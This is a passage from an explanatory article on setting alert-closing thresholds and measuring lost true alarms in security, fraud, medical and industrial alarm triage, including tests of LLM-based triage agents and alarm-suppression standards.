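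Suppose a team has 199 known true alarms that it didn't use to train its model. It scores them all and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. A new true alarm of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 positions above, below or between them, so its chance of scoring below the threshold is 10 in 200, or 5%. This is the basic idea of conformal prediction, and it works however good or bad the model is, though a bad model will have a threshold so low that it closes very few alerts. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) explains that conformal risk control extends the idea to averages such as the false-negative rate.

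The 5% is an average over all the sets of 199 alarms the team might have collected. With an unlucky set, the threshold could lose 7% or 8%. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026), which applies a conformal limit to attack alerts, warns that the limit doesn't guarantee every test split will stay below it.

Neyman-Pearson classification gives a stronger guarantee. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds* describes a version by Tong and colleagues that chooses the threshold so that the error stays below the limit with high probability. To be 95% confident that the loss rate is below 5%, the team in the example would have to set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth. The lower threshold closes fewer alerts, so reviewers have to spend more time checking the rest.

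Both methods need known true alarms. Guaranteeing a loss rate below 2% with 95% confidence requires at least 149 of them, and with exactly 149, the threshold has to be set at the lowest score among them. The Illinois computing centre recorded 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, which is too few for this guarantee, but a bank with thousands of confirmed frauds would have enough.

Syed and Yasaei tested what happens when a team skips this kind of correction. Their software limits a different quantity, the share of silenced heart alarms that were true, but the same risk applies here. They tried many settings on one set of alarms and kept the one that silenced the most while appearing to meet a 5% limit. On new alarms, the chosen setting exceeded the limit in two thirds of runs. The setting that looks best out of many does so partly by luck. They estimated that, with the full correction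 for 885 settings, they would need about 4,000 labelled alarms to meet the limit reliably, but they had only 1,555.

The limit also held only on average. Over three training runs, among patients with no usable pulse signal, 16 of 213 silenced alarms (7.5%) were true, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) where all signals were present. A hospital could meet its limit overall and still exceed it for the patients with the poorest monitoring.

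### Why new attacks break the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that future true alarms resemble the ones the team used to set the threshold. Formally, the old and new alarms must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. This assumption can fail in three ways.

First, the known true alarms may include only those that an earlier filter passed, since nobody investigated the alerts it closed. Suppose the old filter lost 30% of true alarms, and the new filter gives low scores to those same alarms. If the team sets the new threshold to lose 5% of the known true alarms, the total loss is 30% plus 5% of the remaining 70%, or about 34%. To avoid this, the team has to include true alarms found in random samples of closed alerts, weighted as before.

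The mix of attacks may also change. Suppose a filter closes 1% of true alarms from scanning and 41% of those from stolen passwords. If stolen passwords account for one true alarm in ten and scanning for the rest, the overall loss rate is 5%. If the share from stolen passwords doubles, the loss rate rises to 9%, even though the filter still closes the same percentage of each type.

The pruning stage loses the most true alarms when the type of attack is completely new. Kisielewicz and colleagues measured this with models that read web requests and either close them or send them on for slower examination. The models read every request, so they partly act as detectors, but the threshold for closing a request works as it would for alerts. They left one type of attack at a time out of the training and threshold-setting data, and applied a conformal rule meant to close at most 5% of attacks.

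| Model | Known attack types closed | Path traversal closed when left out | Log4Shell closed when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on the known types | 1.2% | 65% | 43% |
| Simple text-fragment model, trained on the known types | 4.7% | 90% | 80% |
| Jev, with no training on local data | 1.3% | 2% | 2% |
| Clef, with no training on local data | 3.5% | 9% | 3% |

Path traversal attacks get a server to return files from outside its public folders. When the training data included these attacks, ModernBERT forwarded 99.8% of them while forwarding at most 5% of harmless traffic. When the data didn't include them, it forwarded 55%. In that case the attacks were unlike anything the model or its threshold had been fitted to, though they weren't unusually hard to recognise.

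Kisielewicz and colleagues also trained ModernBERT ten times on the same data. Every version recognised at least 98% of the known attacks, but the share of unfamiliar path traversal attacks they sent on ranged from 50% to 81%. A company could test two versions on known attacks, find them equally good and unknowingly install the one that misses far more new attacks.

Jev and Clef, two commercial models, did much better. Their makers don't fully disclose the training data, and these attacks are public, so either model may have seen them in training. Even so, the limit didn't hold for every kind of attack. Jev's rule closed about 5% of recent exploits overall but 23% of those that bypass a login. Clef's closed 7% overall and 47% of the login bypasses. Many login-bypass requests look like ordinary use of the application.

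Fraud detection has the same problem, and fraudsters can learn what gets through. Someone who finds that small transfers to new accounts succeed will send more of them, so last year's confirmed frauds will no longer be a fair guide to new ones. A guaranteed threshold is a sensible starting point, but the team still needs to sample closed alerts to check whether the guarantee holds.

### When the reviewers are wrong

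Every method except planting relies on someone to judge which alerts were true, and when true alarms are this rare, even a few wrong judgments can distort the measured loss rate. Suppose reviewers recognise every true alarm but wrongly call one harmless alert in 1,000 an attack. If they reviewed all 10,000 alerts in the daily example, they would add about nine false finds to the three true alarms among the closed alerts, and about one to the seven that got through. The measured loss rate would be 12/(12 + 8), or 60%, twice the real 30%. This is Axelsson's base-rate problem applied to the audit. A second person should check every apparent lost alarm before the team counts it, which adds little work because there are so few.

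If reviewers miss the same share of true alarms among the alerts the filter closed as among those it let through, L and P shrink by the same proportion and the loss rate doesn't change. But if they miss a larger share among the closed alerts, the estimate is too low. For example, if they recognise 90% of the true alarms that got through but only 60% of those the filter closed, they will measure a true loss rate of 30% as 22%.

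That gap is likely for several reasons. A reviewer who knows that the filter closed an alert expects it to be harmless, and one who reads the AI's explanation first may simply agree with it. Teams can reduce both effects by mixing sampled alerts into the ordinary queue and hiding the filter's verdict. This blinding can't help when the closed alerts are harder to judge, or when the filter learned its mistakes from the same reviewers.

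To measure how many true alarms reviewers miss, the team can slip known true alarms into the sample. If reviewers recognise 16 of 20, the team should divide the number of lost alarms they find by 0.8. The less the planted alarms resemble the ones the filter loses, the less accurate this correction is. Waiting a few weeks before the review can also help, because an intruder or fraudster may have left clearer evidence by then.

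In announcing an AI agent that checks closed tickets, PwC says that security teams usually sample about 10% of them and that its agent reviews them all. Reviewing every ticket would remove sampling error but not errors of judgement. A second model may miss the same true alarms as the first, and their agreement would then look like proof that none were lost. A team could use such an agent to decide which closed alerts people should review more often, as long as people also review a random sample of the alerts whose closure the agent approved.

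### The least a deployer should report

Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing filters on alerts newer than the training data and reporting how performance declines over time. Canale recommends fixing thresholds before the test, counting attacks as well as alerts, and including types of attack not used for tuning. These recommendations also make sense for a filter already in use.

The table sets out a minimum, filled in for one month of the weighted-sampling example. In that month, the team found 12 lost alarms near the threshold and none among the low-scoring alerts. The incident and test figures are also invented.

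| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Period, version and threshold | 1–30 June, version 4, threshold unchanged |
| What counts as true | Any alert from an attempted or successful intrusion |
| Alerts received and closed | 300,000 received, about 270,000 closed |
| True alarms passed on (P) | 210 |
| Closed alerts reviewed, and how the team chose them | 5,000 of 30,000 near the threshold and 4,000 of 240,000 low-scoring, at random within each group |
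| Lost alarms found, before and after weighting (L) | 12 found, 72 after weighting |
| Loss rate per alert, with a range | 26%, plausibly 15% to 62% |
| Incidents with every useful alert closed | 2 found |
| Planted events lost, by type | 0 of 60 familiar, 7 of 20 of types left out of training |
| How reviewers worked | Verdict hidden, second person checked each find, 16 of 20 known true alarms recognised |

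The range allows for chance in both groups of closed alerts, but not for reviewers' errors. If reviewers missed one in five true alarms among the closed alerts but none among those passed on, the corrected estimate would be 30% instead of 26%.

A team that knows its break-even loss rate can use even a range as wide as 15% to 62%, though a supplier would rather advertise that 99.97% of closed alerts were harmless. If the team's break-even rate is 70% because it used to leave most of its queue unread, even the top of the range is acceptable. If the rate is only 10%, even the bottom of the range is too high, and the team should close fewer alerts without waiting for a better estimate.

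## Ways to cut noise that lose fewer true alarms

If a triage system gets no better at telling true alarms from false ones, closing more alerts means losing more true alarms. The blood-pressure check on heart alarms avoided that trade-off for most types of alarm because it used a signal that the original alarm didn't use.

Other designs can also cut false alarms without losing true ones if they search more thoroughly, connect related alerts or repair a faulty sensor. Applying a stricter rule to the same evidence will still lose true alarms, however elaborate the rule is.

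### More evidence before closing

The simpler agents in ALERT-BENCH, which lost 40–70% of attack alerts, searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating one. Tsegai and colleagues built AIDA to change that. It uses the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same search tools, but divides the work among three agents.

The first agent, the Strategist, decides what evidence it needs. An ordinary program runs the searches and adds the results to a shared record that no agent can rewrite. After at most five searches, the Strategist must propose a verdict and cite the entries that support it.

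The Adversary then challenges the proposal. It sees the verdict and the record but not the Strategist's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the same mistake. It checks whether the record supports each claim and can point out contrary evidence or gaps, but it can't run searches.

The Judge reads both and decides. It may escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of malicious activity. To close one, it needs positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing, and a search that finds nothing is not enough. If something important is missing, the Judge can order another round, up to three in total.

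In one test case, a user logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes, and the Strategist proposed that this was an attack. The Adversary replied that every login had succeeded and come from the same internal address, as happens when a mail program reconnects. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

AIDA lost 3.1% of the attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best simpler design. It sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the simpler designs, but 18.0% of the alerts in the sample were attacks, so even a perfect system would have sent nearly as many. AIDA escalated 95 more alerts than the best simpler design, and 84 of them were attacks. On the bell-curve assumption, d′ rose from 3.3 to about 4.1. If the simpler design had lowered its threshold until it also lost 3.1% of the attacks, it would have escalated roughly 70 harmless alerts, compared with AIDA's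 12.

The 18.4% figure wouldn't hold in a SOC where attacks are rarer. In the running example of 10 true alarms among 10,000 alerts, analysts would get about 127 alerts a day at the same error rates, including nearly all 10 true alarms.

Tsegai and colleagues also removed parts of AIDA and tested each version on 300 of the alerts.

| Version | Attack alerts lost, of 54 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 246 | Tokens per alert |
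|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

When run alone, the Strategist lost no more attack alerts than the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The other two agents mostly removed false alarms. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, always to close a harmless alert. It never restored an attack alert that the Strategist had dismissed, and it never ordered a second round.

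So better searching probably accounts for most of the drop in lost true alarms. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, and it always found at least some records before deciding on an attack alert. A SOC might do nearly as well with the first agent alone, though a difference of one or two alerts in 54 is weak evidence.

The improvement also came entirely from web-scanning alerts, which made up 220 of the 225 attack alerts. AIDA missed three of those 220 and four of the other five, including one of the two about an intruder gaining extra privileges. The best simpler design also caught one of those five. The researchers had adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have improved its results.

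They then ran AIDA on a second recording from the same Austrian collection, in which the attacker also cracked passwords and stole data. It lost one of 20 attack alerts and escalated two harmless ones. In the lost case, the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker's scanner had requested only once, and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge had only that record to work from and agreed to close the alert.

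The choice of model matters at least as much as the design. On the 300 alerts, Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, made as many errors of each kind as GPT-4.1. The much larger GPT-OSS 120B lost 39% of the attack alerts, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 91%. A team that changes the model has to measure the loss rate again.

### Limits on what the model may close

In Canale's simulated company, language models that could close any alert lost 31% and 44% of the detected attacks. His complete pipeline limits which alerts the model can close. It sends rare, severe signals straight to analysts, along with any other alert that has a risk score of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 4 reviews only the remaining alerts, and it can close one only if it rates the alert benign with at least 90% confidence.

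Over three two-day simulations, adding the model cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The detectors found 127 attacks, and the fixed rules ensured that 102 of them reached analysts. The model lost none of the other 25, but it lost four of 23 in the three later simulations described above, so the first result was partly luck.

Some of this protection comes only from a stricter threshold for closing alerts. Canale found that the limits on the model's authority kept four attacks from being closed in the first three simulations, but let through 2.5 more false alarms a day. The limits also depend on the model's stated confidence being accurate. A small model he trained gave 90% for every answer, so the confidence limit never stopped it, and one version lost 15 of the 25 attacks.

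The largest improvement came from giving the model better alerts. In one simulation, 37% of the planted attacks reached analysts after Gemini 4 filtered the alerts when the earlier stage scored each person, device and program separately. This rose to 67% when the earlier stage also used tuned rules and the links between people, devices and programs. Analysts received 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases.

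The scoring works as follows. Each signal has a score s, which the system reduces if the rule behind it fires often. If the rule fires f times a day, the signal's weight is

$w = \dfrac{s}{1 + f/10}$

A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.08 if the rule fires 90 times. The weight then raises the existing risk r of whatever the signal concerns:

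$r_{\text{new}} = 1 - (1 - r)(1 - w)$

Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each produce a combined risk of 0.75. In the linked version, each signal also adds 40% of its weight to the entities connected to the one it concerns. An unfamiliar laptop, a login at night and an unusual job on a server may each look minor, but their weights combine if the same person is responsible for them.

To isolate the effect of the links, Canale kept the signals the same and allowed ten false alarms a day. Among attacks that left traces in several layers of the company's systems, linking raised the share found from 62% to 81%. Among attacks confined to one layer, the share rose only from 63% to 66%. Linking therefore improved the ability to tell attacks from false alarms, mainly when there were traces in several layers to link, as one would expect.

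True alarms can still disappear when the only rule they trigger is a noisy one. When the simulated company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, "never seen before" became a common signal and lost most of its weight. The scoring then found 5% of attacks that used new malicious programs, down from 70%. A classifier that examined the program files found 95% of these attacks, with a few false alarms a day.

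Limits on closing alerts also don't help find attacks that never raise an alert, which is why the pipeline found only 17% of attacks of the types held out from tuning.

### Reading from the top of a ranked list

A team can also have software rank the alerts without closing any, then read down the list until the day ends. In Canale's simulations, a team that read the ten highest-ranked case files each day, each holding one entity's alerts over 24 hours, would have found 46% of the attacks with linked scoring and 25% with tuned rules. The simulated company has 200 staff and suffers about 35 attacks a day, far more than a real company of that size would, so the percentages are mainly useful for comparing the two rankings.

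Analysts don't read alerts at the bottom of the list, just as they don't read closed ones. When there is more noise, they also get through a smaller share of the list before they stop. When Canale multiplied the company's people and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one of the better pipelines found within ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%. More harmless alerts now ranked above the attacks, though the attacks were no harder to recognise. U.S. Bank's caps had a similar effect as the bank grew.

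The one advantage of ranking alerts over closing them is that unread alerts stay open. A later signal about the same account can move an old alert up the list, and a manager can see how many alerts the team isn't reading. Ranking loses this advantage if unread alerts expire at midnight.

### Groups of related alerts

The Illinois break-in raised 1,101 alerts, which an analyst would much rather have received as one case. In *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres*, Eckhoff, Flydal and colleagues (2025) tested a way to group alerts into cases. Their method connects two alerts if they share a username or an internet address and occur close together in time. They ran it on 2.7 million alerts from the Austrian recordings.

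In groups that contained an attack, about 82% of the alerts belonged to the same step of that attack, compared with 30% when Eckhoff and colleagues grouped alerts by time alone. Most of the difference came from one kind of data theft that produced a very large number of groups. Without it, the figures were 99.9% and 95.7%. They also chose a separate time limit for each type of attack, from a few seconds to 100 seconds, which a SOC can't do before it knows which attack it is dealing with.

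Grouping discards no alerts, but one decision can now close many of them. If only 30% of a group's alerts relate to an attack, an analyst who opens three at random has about a 34% chance of seeing none of those and may close the whole group. An attack can also be split across several groups if the intruder pauses for longer than the time limit, and each part may look harmless. A proxy server that many people share can cause unrelated alerts to be grouped together because they have the same address. Eckhoff and colleagues suggest excluding such addresses.

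### Repairs at the source

Factories and refineries have the same problem, and much of their noise comes from a few sources. According to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), it isn't unusual for 10 to 20 measurement points to produce most of a plant's alarms, sometimes up to 80%. In many control rooms, more than half of the alarms that stay on are for motors that aren't running. Siemens sells alarm software, but anyone with a plant's alarm log can check these claims.

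Replacing a faulty sensor removes false alarms and shouldn't lose any true ones. Making an alarm depend on the state of the equipment is riskier. Suppressing a low-flow alarm while the pump is off makes sense, unless the signal showing that the pump is off is wrong. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) therefore requires that an unreliable signal never suppress an alarm. The blood-pressure check for heart alarms has a similar safeguard.

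In security, false alarms may come from a faulty inventory of devices and their owners. When Canale removed this inventory, his scoring produced 64% more false alarms. Keeping the inventory up to date reduces noise without closing any alerts.

A more precise rule can also help. One of Canale's detectors for unusually large data transfers did not account for the time of day. It raised alerts about nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 planted surges in copied data. New detectors that compared each transfer with what was normal for that hour found 29 of 39 large data thefts and added no false alarms. Canale designed this fix after seeing which attacks the pipeline had missed, so it may work less well on others, and a thief who copied data during the backup might still go unnoticed.

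Repairs don't always work. The new electrode routine in Mammone's hospital study, for example, didn't make critical heart alarms more reliable.

### Waiting for more data

A short delay can remove alarms for conditions that correct themselves. According to Siemens, the main American standard for plant alarms suggests starting with a delay of 15 seconds for flow and pressure and 60 seconds for level and temperature. Siemens also cites a study in which delays and other setting changes together cut operators' alarms by 45–90%.

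Waiting before raising an alarm can shorten the queue and help separate true alarms from false ones, because the later data are new evidence, as the 30-second event in the heart-alarm contest showed. But a true event that ends during the delay never raises an alarm, and every other true alarm arrives later. If a tank will overflow ten minutes after it reaches its alarm level and the operator needs nine and a half minutes to stop it, a 60-second delay is too long.

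A slow attacker can exploit a system that waits for several weak signals to add up. In Canale's scoring, risk halves every six hours without new evidence, so after a day only a sixteenth of it remains. A longer half-life would catch more slow attackers but also let unrelated events add up. When he lengthened it from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

### Suppressions that expire

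Every method so far leaves some alarms that staff will want to silence by hand. According to Digital Refining, process industries have had written rules for this since at least 1999, when EEMUA, an association of companies that use engineering equipment, published EEMUA 191, its guide to alarm systems. The American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009.

ISA-18.2 recognises three kinds of suppression. An operator can "shelve" a nuisance alarm for a limited time, after which it returns automatically. Engineers can design an alarm to stay silent in certain plant states, such as when a pump is off. Maintenance staff can take an alarm out of service during repairs. The control system must be able to list the alarms that are shelved or out of service, so the next shift can see what is silent.

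The Norwegian guideline, which draws on EEMUA 191, distinguishes suppressing an alarm from filtering it. A suppressed alarm disappears from the main screen but stays in the detailed displays and the log, while a filtered alarm isn't available anywhere. The guideline advises against filtering. It also calls for the name of the person responsible for each change, the reason, and the expected duration if the change is temporary.

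The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Control room management* requires operators of hazardous liquid pipelines to check their alarms regularly. Each month they must identify the safety-related points where staff have inhibited alarms, and each year they must review the whole alarm plan. They must also fix any deficiencies they find.

Security teams could apply the same controls to detection-rule exclusions, which usually stay in place for years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest giving each exclusion an expiry or review date and warning maintainers before they narrow the only rule that covers a technique. If the antivirus exclusion from the first section expired after a year, the next upgrade would set off the rule, and someone would have to decide whether to renew the exclusion.

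Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also offer a way to prioritize exclusions for review. An attacker without special privileges could match 64% of the 5,336 excluded file names and locations by choosing the right file name. Reviewers could start with the 657 that are broad and this easy to match, and leave alone the 984 that are narrow and would require privileged access to match. One maintainer had already replaced five exclusions for bare file names, such as chrome.exe, with three full file paths, which are harder to imitate.

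There is little evidence that any of these controls reduces the number of lost true alarms. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran didn't test their proposals. The performance targets in ISA-18.2, as Siemens lists them, cover how many alarms operators receive, how long alarms stay on and how many are high priority, but not how many true alarms are lost. One target is an average of no more than one or two alarms every ten minutes. A manager trying to meet that target could be tempted to suppress alarms, much as U.S. Bank's managers capped alarms to match staffing levels.

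The argument for expiry dates therefore rests mostly on common sense. Adding a date takes little effort, and it brings a forgotten exclusion back to someone's attention. But the noise returns when the exclusion expires, and a busy analyst may renew every exclusion without checking it. ISA, which publishes the standard, warns that even an alarm system that works well can deteriorate if nobody enforces the rules on changes.

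### Costs

AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert with GPT-4.1, compared with 1.6 cents for the cheapest simpler design. At 10,000 alerts a day, that is about $400,000 a year instead of $58,000. The Strategist alone would cost perhaps $75,000 a year, if price is proportional to token count. Canale's pipeline cost about $1 a day in model fees, because the cheaper stages left Gemini 4 with about 80 alerts a day to read.

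AIDA also took 12.7 seconds per alert. That delay hardly matters for most security alerts, but it is too long for alerts about card payments or cardiac arrest.

Human review takes more work and slows the response. Canale compared automatic containment of attacks with having a person review every alert first. The automatic version contained 17 attacks, took a median of 8.9 minutes and needed six human reviews a day, but two of its 16 daily actions hit legitimate activity. With human review of every alert, the team contained 32 attacks but took a median of 28.7 minutes and did 76 reviews a day. If each review takes 15 minutes, that is 19 hours of work a day, compared with an hour and a half for the automatic version.
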